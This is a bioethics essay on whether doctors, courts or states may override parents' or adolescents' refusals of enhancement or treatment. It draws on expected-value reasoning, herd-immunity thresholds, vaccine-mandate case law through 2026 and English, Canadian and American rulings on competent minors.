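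The complaint that the child never chose to be enhanced is weak on its own because, as Harris pointed out, she wouldn't have chosen to go without enhancement either. But if the procedure will still work when she is 18, she can decide for herself only if her parents refuse it now. Whether being able to choose is worth twelve years without the benefit depends on how much she would lose by waiting.

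### When waiting costs something

Let *p* be the chance that the grown woman would endorse the procedure. Call the benefit of having it now *B1* and the benefit of having it later *B2*, and let *C* be the cost to her if she has it now and would have refused. If the provider acts now, the expected result is *p* × *B1* minus (1 − *p*) × *C*. If everyone waits, she will have the procedure only if she wants it, which is worth *p* × *B2*. So acting now is better when

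*p*(*B1* − *B2*) > (1 − *p*)*C*

Suppose that the procedure is worth 10 points of well-being now and 7 later, and that having it unwillingly would reduce her well-being by 6. Waiting loses 3 points if she would have endorsed it and avoids a loss of 6 if she wouldn't. Acting now is better only if *p* is greater than two-thirds. If waiting forfeits the whole benefit, *p* need only exceed 0.375. The table shows the value *p* must exceed in other cases, with *B1* always at 10.

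| Benefit if she waits (*B2*) | Cost of 2 if she would have refused | Cost of 6 | Cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 67% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 | 40% | 67% | 87% |
| 4 | 25% | 50% | 77% |
| 0 | 17% | 37.5% | 67% |

If she loses nothing by waiting, no probability short of certainty is high enough. Darby argues this way about circumcising healthy boys. He holds that the only significant medical benefits, a lower risk of penile cancer and of sexually transmitted infections, don't apply until adulthood, so the decision can safely wait. Religious parents would answer that belonging to their community from infancy is a benefit that a man circumcised at 18 has missed. They may accept the reasoning but reject the value he gives *B2*.

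The formula rightly counts the regret both of a woman who wishes she had been given the procedure as a child and of one who was given it and wishes she hadn't been. But it leaves out several things that matter here.

It ignores the damage done by overruling her parents. If that damage amounts to 4 points, as in the earlier example, the provider needs a *p* above 62.5 percent even when she will never get another chance.

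It also gives no value to her choosing for herself. A woman who would have agreed to the procedure may still mind that nobody asked her. If making the choice is worth 3 points to her, waiting leaves her no worse off in the two-thirds example. This consideration does not apply when the procedure works only in childhood, because then she never gets to choose, whatever her parents do.

The most serious difficulty is that *p* may depend on whether she has the procedure. Suppose that 90 percent of women who had it at six are glad of it, but only 40 percent of women with ordinary memories would ask for it at 18. If the benefits and drawbacks are the same, the first figure is above the two-thirds threshold and the second is below it. Neither group is mistaken about how it feels. Feinberg described a similar paradox of self-determination in upbringing, that parents are supposed to respect the preferences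 of an adult whose preferences they are helping to form. He answered that a child has a character of her own from early on, and that parents should work with it. That helps when a girl already loves music and wants lessons, but it helps less with a procedure that would change how she remembers everything that happens to her from the age of six.

Mills would add that Feinberg's approach gives too much weight to the future adult and too little to the child. The formula has the same fault, because it depends on what a woman will think and leaves out whether the six-year-old is frightened of the procedure. The omission is larger for the fifteen-year-old, who can already give reasons. How much trust those reasons deserve depends partly on how well people his age make decisions.

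### Waiting for a better version

The formula so far assumes that the procedure will be no better in twelve years than it is today. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, thinks that enthusiasts for enhancement can't easily assume this, because they rely on continued technological progress to make enhancement possible. He suggests that if enhancements improved about as fast as consumer electronics, an enhancement would seem clunky after five years and embarrassingly out of date after ten.

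People could replace some enhancements, such as a drug or an external device, but would be stuck with others. An embryo can be selected or modified only once, and surgery may leave scar tissue or remove what a later device would need. People with such enhancements would be ahead of everyone else for a few years, then behind younger people for several decades. Sparrow thinks that people's peak relative to others, which now lasts perhaps 20 to 30 years, might shrink to two or three years in their early twenties. Many would also regret not having waited. In some cases they could be worse off than if they had never been enhanced. For example, a person might never learn to read because an implant gave him direct access to the internet, and the implant might then stop working when its manufacturer went out of business.

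Sparrow agrees with Savulescu that a good memory is valuable apart from competition, but argues that someone who wanted it only for that reason would still have to compete with younger people with better memories. He acknowledges that if improvements took decades, people might accept falling behind slowly, as they already do when they age.

Suppose that having the memory procedure at six is worth 10 points to the girl, spread evenly over the next 80 years, and that each year the version on offer improves by 5 percent of today's. She can have it only once. If she waits until 18, she gets 68 years of a version that is 60 percent better, worth 13.6 points. *B2* is now larger than *B1*, so acting at six can't be the better choice, however likely she is to endorse it. But waiting until 36 would be better still, at 15.6 points. The argument from obsolescence therefore doesn't show that she should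 stop waiting at adulthood, which matters instead because she can by then weigh the delay herself.

Sparrow writes that children will be better off the longer their parents delay, but "will miss out altogether" if their parents delay too long. He thinks that once such enhancements are on sale, parents have good reason to take them rather than wait, because their children will otherwise fall behind. Yet the same parents might reasonably prefer a world in which nobody could take them. He concludes that a society might be right to prohibit enhancements that can't be updated. His argument suggests that a couple who refuse aren't being irrational about progress, but it doesn't settle whether a provider should honor their refusal.

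If a procedure works only on a young brain, waiting for a better version mostly doesn't help. Even an excellent version that appears when the girl is 18 is no use to her if it works only on six-year-olds. Her parents could wait a year or two while the procedure would still work on her, but beyond that they would be choosing between today's version and none.

### Cochlear implants

Some deaf children already face a choice of this kind. A cochlear implant is a surgically placed device that converts sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve. Sparrow explains that the brain has to learn to interpret those signals, so audiologists typically recommend that children who are deaf before they learn to speak receive the implant as early as possible. A girl in this position can't wait until she is 18 to decide and expect the implant to help her as much. Most doctors would consider the implant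 a treatment, so the comparison with enhancement concerns only the timing.

In the formula, this means that *B2* is small. If an implant were worth 10 points in infancy and 2 in adulthood, and harmed someone who would have refused it by 6 points, acting early would be better whenever *p* was above 43 percent. The real values depend on how much spoken language a child loses with each year of delay, and on how well she can live without it.

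Deaf parents may think that a deaf child can live very well without a cochlear implant. Darby notes that some deaf people regard deafness as a linguistic identity or a minority culture that deserves the same standing as any other. This view received wide attention in 2002, when the public learned that a deaf couple had chosen a deaf sperm donor in the hope of having a deaf child. The couple's defenders said that parents naturally want their children to belong to their own culture. Parents who refuse an implant can say the same, and their child already exists and will grow up in a signing household with or without the implant.

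Many critics of the couple argued that a child's future should be kept open. Hladek, one of these critics, argued that it is also wrong to leave a child deaf when an implant could help, since the child might well prefer to hear. Davis imagines a mother who deliberately catches an infection during pregnancy so that her baby will be born deaf. If being deaf is less desirable than hearing, Davis says, that baby has been harmed. Parents who refuse an implant act less drastically, since they take no hearing away, but they too leave their child with fewer options as an adult.

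On the whole, the open future argument favors the implant. A child who has one can also learn to sign, and she can stop using the device when she grows up, whereas an adult who never had one can no longer learn to hear as she could have in infancy. Deaf parents can answer, as Mills might, that this gives more weight to the child's future than to her present. A deaf child whose parents sign shares a language with them from the start, and can joke, quarrel and be comforted in it. This is a strong reply to the claim that refusing the implant leaves her without a language, but a weaker reason for refusing, because the family can go on signing with a child who has an implant.

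Asking the grown woman wouldn't necessarily settle the matter. If she grew up deaf among people who sign, she may be glad that nobody operated on her, but she might have been equally glad of an implant if she had received one as a baby. Choosing between these answers requires someone to judge which life is better, and keeping her future open was supposed to leave that judgment to her.

The parents of the six-year-old have a stronger case for refusing than deaf parents who refuse an implant for their child, even if the memory procedure works only in childhood. A deaf child without an implant will live among people who mostly communicate by speech. The girl will have the same kind of memory as nearly everyone she meets, at least until most of them are enhanced. On the moderate reading of Feinberg's right, she will reach adulthood with the range of choices she is entitled to, although she will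 have lost one that she might have wanted.

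## Whether protecting other people justifies overruling a refusal

Parents who refuse a blood transfusion for their child put only that child at risk, but parents who refuse a measles vaccine also put other people at risk, such as a baby in the same waiting room who is too young to be vaccinated. Even if they know their own child better than any doctor does, that doesn't justify the risk to the baby. Mill's rule allows force to prevent harm to others, who here include people outside the family. A state may therefore have grounds to overrule the vaccine refusal even if it accepts every argument for deferring to parents about raising their own children.

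The same reasoning could justify a compulsory enhancement, but only if a child who went without it would be dangerous to other people.

### How many people have to be immune

Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by its basic reproduction number, *R0*, the average number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. The usual estimate for measles is 12 to 18.

If a share *v* of the population is immune, an infected person passes the disease to only *R0* × (1 − *v*) others. An outbreak shrinks when that number is below 1:

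*R0*(1 − *v*) < 1, so *v* > 1 − 1/*R0*

For measles, the threshold is about 92% if *R0* is 12 and about 94% if it is 18. Above the threshold, outbreaks die out even though some people could still catch the disease. This effect, called herd immunity, protects the baby in the waiting room.

The formula assumes that immunity is complete, but vaccines sometimes fail. International Business Times' *US Loses Measles Elimination Status as Cases Top 5,400 in Worst Outbreak* reports that two doses of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine are about 97% effective. Dividing the threshold by 0.97 gives the share of people who need the vaccine.

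| *R0* | Share who must be immune | Share who must have a 97% effective vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 80% | 82% |
| 12 | 92% | 95% |
| 15 | 93% | 96% |
| 18 | 94% | 97% |

The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Suppose there are 20 schools of equal size, and every pupil is vaccinated in 19 of them but none in the other. Average coverage is 95%, but measles could spread through the unvaccinated school almost as if the vaccine didn't exist. The Pan American Health Organization therefore asks for 95% coverage with two doses in every community, as The Rio Times' *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (2026) reports.

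### One family's share of the risk

One unvaccinated child in a school of 500 lowers coverage by only 0.2 percentage points, and most unvaccinated children never start an outbreak, so parents who say that their refusal makes no difference are usually right. But some unvaccinated children do start outbreaks. New York City's health department traced 44 measles cases to a single child with a religious exemption, according to *Miller v. McDonald* (2026), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. Of the people infected, 26 were students who also had religious exemptions, so the first family's refusal did more harm because other families had refused too.

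Parents can also object that the people they endanger have mostly refused the vaccine themselves. The United States had 5,412 confirmed measles cases in 2026 by November 12, and International Business Times reports that 96% were in people who were unvaccinated or whose vaccination status was unknown. But more than half were in people under 19, most of whom would have had little say in whether they were vaccinated. About 2% of cases, or roughly 108, were in people who had received both doses. By mid-November, states had reported ten measles deaths for the year, although federal officials had confirmed only six, according to The Korea Times' *US loses measles elimination status after nearly three decades* (2026).

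Where vaccination coverage is comfortably above the herd immunity threshold, a single refusal endangers almost nobody. The parents who refuse still rely on families who accepted sore arms and a small risk of side effects. That seems unfair, but unfairness is a weaker reason to interfere than danger. It might justify asking the family to contribute in some other way, but it hardly justifies vaccinating the child against the parents' wishes.

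A state would have difficulty limiting exemptions to the number herd immunity can withstand, because families who refuse tend to live near each other. Shortly before New York ended its religious exemption, only 1.53% of students in private and parochial schools were using it, but in six schools in Rockland County the figure was as high as 20%.

### Exclusion, fines and force

In 1902, as smallpox spread in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the board of health ordered residents to get vaccinated. Henning Jacobson, a pastor who said that an earlier vaccination had made him ill, refused, and a court fined him $5. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the state's power to require vaccination. Justice Harlan wrote that constitutional liberty doesn't free a person from all restraint at all times. But Jacobson was an adult, and the Court approved a fine, not vaccination by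 force. In *Zucht v. King* (1922), the Court also let a city keep children without a vaccination certificate out of school.

The European Court of Human Rights considered both fines and exclusion from nursery school in *Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2021). Czech law required parents to have their children vaccinated against nine diseases. Pavel Vavřička had refused vaccines for his two teenagers, and the authorities fined him 3,000 koruna, about €110. The other applicants were young children whom nursery schools had turned away or removed. By 16 votes to 1, the judges found no violation of the right to private life. They appealed to social solidarity, the idea that it is fair to ask most people to accept a very small risk to protect those who can't have a vaccine. They also found the penalties moderate, because Vavřička had to pay only once, the excluded children could still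 go to primary school, and no child was vaccinated by force.

The court relied on the child's own interests as well as the protection of other people. One of the vaccines Vavřička refused was against tetanus, which doesn't spread from person to person. The judges held that a state may make such a vaccine compulsory too, because every child should have protection against serious disease. This argument could extend to some enhancements that herd immunity would never justify. The one dissenter, Krzysztof Wojtyczek, thought the court should have examined the case for each disease separately. If the justification is danger to others, he is surely right, since polio and tetanus then need different arguments.

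English law doesn't require any childhood vaccine, but this gives little protection to parents whose child is in state care. In *Re H* (2020), a local authority wanted to give a baby in its care the routine vaccines, and the parents objected. Lady Justice King held in the Court of Appeal that the authority could consent without asking a court, unless the child's circumstances were unusual, because a care order gave it a share of parental responsibility. Her reasons were mainly about the baby's welfare. If the baby had been living with the parents, they could have declined the same vaccines. In Scotland, Lord Braid's remarks about routine tetanus doses suggest that judges would be slow to intervene.

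Forcibly vaccinating children who live with their parents is rare, but during a deadly measles outbreak in Philadelphia in 1991, a court ordered vaccinations for several children whose parents belonged to churches that rejected medicine.

A school that excludes an unvaccinated child protects her classmates directly, but she loses schooling because of her parents' decision. A fine penalizes the parents instead, though wealthy parents can pay it and keep refusing. Neither measure does anything to the child's body, so a doctor can honor a refusal even in a state that uses both.

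### American religious exemptions in late 2026

Every American state excuses children for whom a vaccine would be medically unsafe, and most also accept religious objections. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC data shows increase in vaccine exemptions and less vaccine coverage* (2026) reports that the share of kindergartners with non-medical exemptions rose from 1.9% in 2020–21 to 4.0% in 2025–26. In Idaho it reached 17%.

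The August 2026 update of *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024), from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reports MMR coverage of 92.4%. If the vaccine is 97% effective, about 90% of kindergartners are immune, and in a population like theirs each case would infect between 1.2 and 1.9 other people. In CDC's data, about 280,000 kindergartners had no record of completing the MMR doses, and at least 125,000 of them had no exemption, since only 155,000 kindergartners were exempt from one or more vaccines. A state could therefore raise coverage considerably by helping families get appointments and find missing records, before overruling anyone with a religious objection.

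West Virginia, which had no religious exemption in its statute, had the highest MMR coverage at 98.9%, and Idaho had the lowest at 75.2%, according to Axios' *Kindergarten vaccine exemptions rose in 2025-2026* (2026). This is consistent with the fear that more families refuse when refusing is easy, but comparing two states can't prove that exemptions caused the difference, and Idaho's exemptions don't account for all of its missing vaccinations.

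New York ended its religious exemption in 2019, after the country's worst measles outbreak in more than 25 years. State auditors later found students without the required records at three Amish schools, and the state fined the schools $118,000 in total. The schools and three Amish men sued, relying partly on *Yoder*, and lost in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York.

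On December 8, 2025, the Supreme Court set that judgment aside and told the appeals court to reconsider the case in light of *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, according to Religion Clause's *Supreme Court Remands Amish Parents' Challenge to Ending of Religious Exemptions* (2025). In *Mahmoud*, the Court had sided with parents who wanted to withdraw young children from lessons using LGBTQ-themed storybooks. *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR As Doctrinal Signal* notes that the Court had never before set aside a judgment upholding a vaccine mandate without religious exemptions, and argues that this signal is hard to ignore.

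The appeals court ruled against the Amish again on June 30, 2026. The Amish had argued that their tiny, isolated population posed less risk than all the medically exempt children in the state combined. The judges instead compared religious and medical exemptions as a whole, and added that the legislature had been worried about schools where almost nobody is vaccinated. Measles and other infections had already reached some Amish communities despite their isolation.

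The Amish also argued that vaccination burdens them more than a storybook does, because parents can counter a book's message at home but can't undo an injection. The judges replied that a burden can be heavier without necessarily being of the same kind. *Yoder* and *Mahmoud* protected parents from schooling that would undermine their children's faith, whereas the vaccine law doesn't affect what a child learns or believes.

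That may be a fair reading of the precedents, but it gives parents more protection against a picture book than against a permanent change to their child's body. It also makes *Yoder* less useful to parents who refuse an enhancement, because a law requiring the memory procedure before a child could start school wouldn't teach her any doctrine either. But the Second Circuit also relied on the need to stop contagious diseases, and that reason doesn't apply to the memory procedure.

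WKBW's *Chautauqua Co. Amish school at center of vaccine case that could go* reports that the Amish plaintiffs have asked the Supreme Court to take the case again. In a similar dispute from Maine, James Childs, a Christian who objects to vaccines because some are made using fetal cell lines, couldn't enroll his son in eighth grade. NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026) reports that the justices refused his emergency request on December 3, with Justices Alito and Gorsuch disagreeing. His lawsuit continues, and Associated Press' *Supreme Court rejects emergency appeal for religious exemption to Maine school vaccine* (2026) describes the refusal as "for now".

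In January 2025, West Virginia Governor Patrick Morrisey issued an order allowing religious exemptions from school vaccine requirements, but education officials told schools to keep following the statute. A county judge then sided with parents who wanted exemptions. News and Sentinel's *W.Va. Supreme Court could hear oral arguments in compulsory vaccine lawsuit appeal* (2026) reports that the state's highest court kept the law in force during the appeal. In October 2026, that court combined two cases about the law. WWNR's *WV Supreme Court Consolidates Vaccine Cases, Sets Stage for High‑Level Oral Arguments* reports that the court could hear them that year only on November 4, and would otherwise do so in the term beginning in January 2027.

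A separate West Virginia case shows how a mandate can extend beyond its purpose. An online public school removed Anthony and Krystle Perry's daughter after officials found she wasn't fully vaccinated. A federal appeals court ruled against the family two to one in April 2026, according to *CHD Urges Supreme Court to Protect West Virginians’ Religious Freedom*, an article in The Defender, an anti-vaccine group's publication. The majority stressed the need to protect other people. A girl who studies at home can still spread measles in a shop, and a rule without exceptions encourages every family to vaccinate. But she can't infect her classmates through online lessons, so removing her from the school didn't protect them.

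Florida's officials have gone in the opposite direction from New York's. In September 2025 the state's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, announced that he wanted to end all school vaccine requirements. His department could drop four of them by changing its own rules, but only the legislature could repeal the others, including the one for measles. Ending them all would fully protect parents' decisions but leave other people's children to rely on whatever vaccination coverage remained.

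### When the child wants the vaccine

In England, a fifteen-year-old whose parents refuse a vaccine can consent to it himself if he is competent under *Gillick*. In the United States, the rules vary by state. Oregon lets anyone aged 15 or over consent to medical care, and California lets children of 12 consent to vaccines against sexually transmitted infections. A 2023 Tennessee law requires a parent's consent to vaccinate a minor.

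The District of Columbia went furthest in letting minors decide. Its law, passed in 2020, allowed children aged 11 and over to consent to recommended vaccines if a clinician judged that they understood the decision. If the parents had claimed a religious exemption, the clinician would leave the vaccine off the record the parents could see and send the details directly to the school.

In *Booth v. Bowser* (2022), federal judge Trevor McFadden temporarily blocked the law while parents challenged it. He found it probably conflicted with a federal statute requiring clinicians to give vaccine information to a child's parent or guardian. He also thought it probably violated religious freedom, because it concealed vaccinations specifically from parents with religious exemptions. The ruling is weak evidence against letting capable minors consent, because he didn't hold that no 11-year-old could understand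 a vaccine.

Keeping the vaccination secret is harder to defend than letting the child have it. Parents who don't know about an injection can't watch for a reaction or tell the next doctor about it. The best argument for secrecy is that some children would otherwise be afraid to ask, but that fear could justify a confidential conversation with a doctor without also justifying a record hidden from every religious parent.

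A boy who asks for a vaccine can argue against his parents' veto that he consents to what is done to his own body and that the vaccine would protect other people. If he asked for the memory procedure, he could argue only that he consents.

### Which enhancements would protect other people?

A procedure that made healthy children unusually resistant to infection would resemble a vaccine if it also stopped them from infecting others. If it only kept them from feeling ill, it would be more like a tetanus injection, and parents could refuse it without depriving anyone else of protection. It might even do harm, because infectious children who felt well could still go to school.

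The share of people who would need the procedure depends on how well it blocks transmission. For a disease with an *R0* of 4, the herd-immunity threshold is 75%. If the procedure blocked 90% of transmission, about 83% of people would need it, and the other 17% could refuse without sustaining an outbreak, provided they were spread evenly through the population. If it blocked only 60%, the required share would be 125%, so a government that forced it on everyone would still need another measure to stop the disease.

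Refusing a better memory for the six-year-old doesn't expose anyone else to a risk. It only withholds a possible benefit, such as her becoming a better doctor or discovering a new drug, and nobody thinks a gifted student may be forced into medical school for her future patients. The parents' refusal may even help the six-year-old's classmates slightly, since they would face less competition for the same places.

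Compulsory schooling is justified partly by its benefits to society, but a girl with an ordinary memory will be able to vote, work and obey the law as well as people do now.

### Compulsory moral enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think that people's moral characters can endanger everyone. *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity* (2008) starts from the claim that it is easier to do great harm than great good. As science advances, small groups and eventually individuals may be able to make weapons that could kill nearly everyone. Human sympathy evolved in small communities and extends only weakly to strangers, and traditional teaching has improved it too slowly. But altruism and a sense of fairness have some biological basis, so drugs or genetic changes might strengthen them.

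Persson and Savulescu conclude that safe moral enhancement, if anyone ever develops it, should be "obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water", because the people who need it most would be the least likely to volunteer. They also worry that cognitive enhancement will speed up the spread of dangerous knowledge, which implies that the memory procedure could make the world more dangerous. Anyone who accepted their argument would have a reason, though a tiny one in any single case, to be glad that the six-year-old's parents refused.

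Their argument relies heavily on the size of the possible disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one child in 10 million would grow up to attempt to kill everyone, and that each attempt had a 1% chance of success. Each child would then have a one in a billion chance of destroying humanity. With 8 billion people alive, that is an average of eight deaths for every child whose parents refuse a fully effective moral enhancement. If these numbers were right, refusing the enhancement would be far more dangerous to others than refusing most vaccines.

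Parents would naturally answer that their own child will never do such a thing. Tonkens (2014) uses a similar sentence as the title of his argument against moral enhancement, *'My child will never initiate Ultimate Harm'*. Persson and Savulescu use "Ultimate Harm" to mean making worthwhile life on Earth permanently impossible. The parents would almost certainly be right about their child, but parents who refuse a measles vaccine are also usually right that their child won't start an outbreak.

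A better reply is that the calculation is just as sensitive to tiny risks from the enhancement itself. If the enhancement made people more obedient, and this raised each child's chance of helping to cause a catastrophe by one in a billion, the whole benefit would disappear. No trial could detect an effect that small. Doctors can count measles cases among vaccinated and unvaccinated children, but they have no comparable way to count disasters that moral enhancement prevented.

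The limited evidence on changing moral behaviour also gives little basis for compulsion. Some experiments suggested that oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, makes people more trusting. Others found that it made people favour their own group, which would do little to protect against war. Researchers have questioned how reliable these experiments are.

Herd immunity doesn't apply to moral enhancement. If 95% of people are immune to measles, an outbreak will normally die out and the other 5% are fairly safe. But if one person could build a weapon that killed everyone, enhancing 95% of people would leave the rest as dangerous as before. A government would have to enhance nearly everyone, including families in other countries and the people most determined to avoid it. It could more easily restrict dangerous pathogens and weapons materials, which wouldn't require altering any children.

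Harris objects on different grounds, arguing that people must be free to do wrong if doing right is to have its usual moral value. He worries that moral enhancement would take away what he calls the "freedom to fall". Persson and Savulescu reply that a naturally kind person is no less free for not being tempted by cruelty. That reply works for an enhancement that strengthens sympathy and leaves the person to reason about what to do, but not for one that makes certain actions impossible. A state worried about mass murder would have an obvious motive to prefer the second kind.

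Another problem is who would decide what counts as an improvement. Nearly everyone agrees that measles is bad, but people disagree about when loyalty should give way to fairness, or when a citizen should disobey an unjust law. Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that the people who would have to use moral enhancement wisely are the same imperfect people who need it. Any reform faces this difficulty, but it is especially serious when officials could alter the dispositions of children who might later vote them out.

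Even if moral enhancement worked as intended, it could harm the child. A measles vaccine protects the girl who receives it as well as her classmates. But a procedure that made her much more generous and trusting than everyone around her might benefit other people while leaving her to be taken advantage of throughout her life. Her parents would be refusing to let others use her for their own protection, which is a much better reason than any for refusing a vaccine that is safe for their child.

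## Whether a competent adolescent's refusal should bind

A fifteen-year-old boy who refuses the memory procedure endangers nobody else, so a provider who went ahead could claim to protect only him. An adult who understood the procedure could refuse it for any reason. Judges in several countries have had to decide whether a minor who understands as much as an adult may also refuse, nearly always in cases where refusal might kill the patient. Most have kept the power to overrule the minor, and their reasons depend heavily on the risk of death.

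### The case for binding refusals

A girl who is competent to consent to an operation also has the understanding she needs to refuse it. She has to know what will happen without the operation, or she would have no reason to agree to it. *Re S (Wardship)* (McFarlane, 2025) quotes a list by Mr Justice Cobb, an English family judge, of what a child must be able to do to make a competent decision. The child must understand what the decision involves and what would follow from not pursuing it. Harris, who thinks parents have a duty to enhance, calls it "palpable nonsense" to say that a child is competent to consent to a treatment but not to refuse it (quoted in Lawlor, 2016, *Ambiguities and Asymmetries in Consent and Refusal*).

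One reply is that riskier choices demand more competence. Turning down a blood transfusion can be fatal and accepting one rarely is, so a girl might understand enough to accept but too little to refuse. Tucker, in *Developing Autonomy and Transitional Paternalism*, doubts that this explains the law, because courts overrule adolescents when a refusal threatens their welfare. The reply also favors the refuser in cases of enhancement. Accepting the memory procedure would change the boy for life, while refusing it leaves him as he is, so on this view he needs more competence to accept than to refuse.

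The other main argument is that treating a patient who resists means sedating him or holding him down, which he may resent for the rest of his life even if the treatment works. In 2021 an English court let a young cancer patient refuse blood during surgery, with his hospital's agreement. University Hospital Southampton's *Permission to refuse blood* lists the practical difficulty of making him attend among the reasons for this unusual result.

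Some North American judges have accepted part of this argument. E.G., a 17-year-old Jehovah's Witness in Illinois, had leukemia and refused transfusions with her mother's support. Doctors expected her to die within a month without them, and put her chance of long-term survival with full treatment at 20 to 25 percent. A juvenile court treated the refusal as neglect by her mother and appointed a guardian, who consented to the transfusions. In *In re E.G.* (1989), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a minor may refuse treatment if clear and convincing evidence shows that she appreciates the consequences and can exercise an adult's judgment. Judges must still weigh the minor's right against other interests, including the preservation of life, and a parent's opposition to the refusal would count heavily against it. The ruling removed the finding of neglect, but E.G. had already turned 18, so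 it came too late to affect her treatment.

A.C., a girl in Manitoba, was 14 when Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, caused dangerous bleeding. She refused a blood transfusion, and psychiatrists found that she understood her condition and what refusing might mean. The province's law generally let patients of 16 and over decide for themselves, but required courts to follow the best interests of anyone younger. A judge ordered a transfusion and she recovered. In *A.C. v. Manitoba* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the law by six votes to one. Justice Abella interpreted "best interests" to mean that a young person's views count for more as she matures, and in some cases decide the outcome. Justice Binnie dissented because the law let a judge overrule A.C. on account of her age even though she had shown that she could decide for herself.

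Scotland's Age of Legal Capacity Act 1991 lets a child under 16 consent to medical treatment if a doctor thinks the child understands its nature and possible consequences. Law & Religion UK's *Jehovah's Witnesses and blood transfusion* reports that, in a 2025 case, Lady Tait held that the capacity to consent necessarily includes the capacity to refuse. This is the symmetry between consent and refusal that Harris wants, but she also held that a court can still overrule a capable child's refusal in the child's best interests.

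### Why English courts overrule competent minors

The girl in *Re R* (1991) was 15, suffered from psychosis and was in a local authority's care. Hawkins and Curtice, in *Consent in minors*, explain that she refused medication when she seemed rational, and that the authority then withdrew its consent because it thought her competent. The Court of Appeal allowed the treatment. It found that she wasn't competent, since her condition came and went, but Lord Donaldson added that even a competent minor's refusal would not have been decisive. He compared consent to a key. A competent child and her parents each hold one, and a doctor can treat her with either.

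A year later, *Re W* (1992) concerned a 16-year-old with anorexia who didn't want to move to a specialist unit. By statute, a 16- or 17-year-old's consent to treatment is as effective as an adult's, but the Court of Appeal held that Parliament had not given them a matching power to refuse. Lord Donaldson stopped comparing consent to a key, because keys can lock doors as well as open them, and compared it to a flak jacket instead. The jacket protects a doctor from legal action, and the doctor can get it from the patient, a parent or a court.

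The passages that judges still rely on come from Lord Donaldson's two colleagues, and Mr Justice Cobb (2024) quotes them at length in *Re J (Blood Transfusion)*. Lord Justice Balcombe thought a judge should start strongly inclined to do what such a patient wants, especially if the treatment is invasive, but should override her if refusing would probably kill her or cause severe permanent injury. Lord Justice Nolan wrote that people are free from 18 to do what they wish with their lives, and that a court has a duty to ensure, as far as it can, that children survive to that age.

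Balcombe's example was a 15-year-old Jehovah's Witness who needed blood transfusions in 1990. Mr Justice Ward authorized them, writing that a court should be very slow to let a child martyr himself. The boy refused blood again after he turned 18, and he died. A critic could say that the transfusions only postponed a death he had already chosen. Defenders of the asymmetry can answer that the delay was meant to give him time to change his mind, and that the law let him refuse treatment as an adult when he didn't.

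By 2020 some lawyers thought these decisions were out of date. In a judgment published by The National Archives, a High Court judge deciding on an emergency transfusion called their arguments "powerful" but had no time to resolve them. The Court of Appeal rejected them the next year in the cases of E and F, both competent Jehovah's Witnesses. *Jehovah's Witnesses and blood transfusions for 16- and 17-year-olds* (Granet, 2021) gives their ages as 16 years 8 months and 17 years 5 months. E needed her appendix out, and F had torn his spleen in a motorcycle accident. High Court judges had authorized blood for both in case they bled severely.

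Lawyers for E and F asked for a strong presumption in favor of a competent young person's decision, which only probable death or serious harm could rebut. 39 Essex Chambers' *E & F (Minors)* (2021) explains that the court refused. Welfare remains the overriding principle, and judges should decide in three stages: establish the facts and the risks, ask whether anyone has to act now, and then assess the young person's welfare in the widest sense. The judges noted that people use "risk" to mean either how likely an event is or how bad it would be. E and F faced a small chance of death, so their risk was low in the first sense but high in the second.

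Neither of them needed blood. 39 Essex Chambers report that E had her operation about an hour after the order and went home the next day.

The court also remarked that it very much doubted doctors could use their emergency powers to give a treatment that a capable patient had foreseen and refused. A hospital that wants to overrule a competent adolescent therefore has to ask a judge beforehand rather than wait until the patient is unconscious.

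### The joint bank account

In *Transitional paternalism*, the philosopher Neil Manson (2015) defends the asymmetry between consent and refusal without claiming that refusing takes more competence. He compares it to a joint bank account where either holder can authorize a payment but neither can block the other. If one refuses, the other can still authorize the payment, and nobody has to think the first person incompetent. An adolescent and a court could share power over treatment in the same way. Unlike bank customers, adolescents don't agree to this arrangement, so Manson needs a different justification for it. He thinks young people should acquire adult powers in stages, while others keep a limited power to authorize treatment as a safeguard.

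Lawlor replies with a story about a joint account. Mrs Jones tells her daughter Lisa that she can choose whether to pay her rent, but Mrs Jones has decided to pay it herself if Lisa doesn't. Lawlor says that Lisa has no choice, because the rent will be paid either way. A doctor who asks an adolescent for consent, knowing that a refusal won't stop the treatment, would be deceiving her in the same way.

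In *When is a choice not a choice?*, Manson agrees that such deception would be very hard to justify. He argues that a genuine offer can be asymmetric if a third party also has a say in the outcome. A doctor could tell the patient that her agreement is enough to go ahead, but that if she refuses, he may ask a court to decide. That would be honest, but if courts nearly always side with the hospital, she would also learn that her refusal is unlikely to achieve much.

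Tucker points out that sharing power doesn't have to produce an asymmetry. The law could give adolescents full control over ordinary treatment and no say over treatment they might die without. Under that rule, a girl's agreement to a life-saving operation would have no legal effect, and someone else would have to authorize it. Tucker prefers to let her consent count, because adults have a duty to help young people learn to govern themselves, which they learn partly by taking part in important decisions. This is a good reason to prefer the asymmetry to giving adolescents no say, but a weaker argument against letting the refusal bind as well, since a girl would presumably learn even more from a decision that was fully hers.

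Anthony Skelton, Lisa Forsberg and Isra Black reject both of these defenses in *Overriding Adolescent Refusals of Treatment*, along with the idea that an adolescent's stage of life is enough to justify the rule. They instead defend the rule by appealing to well-being. That seems closer to what judges do, but it makes overriding a refusal depend on how much good the treatment would do, so it could in principle justify overriding the refusal of an enhancement with a large enough benefit.

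### The boy whose refusal stood

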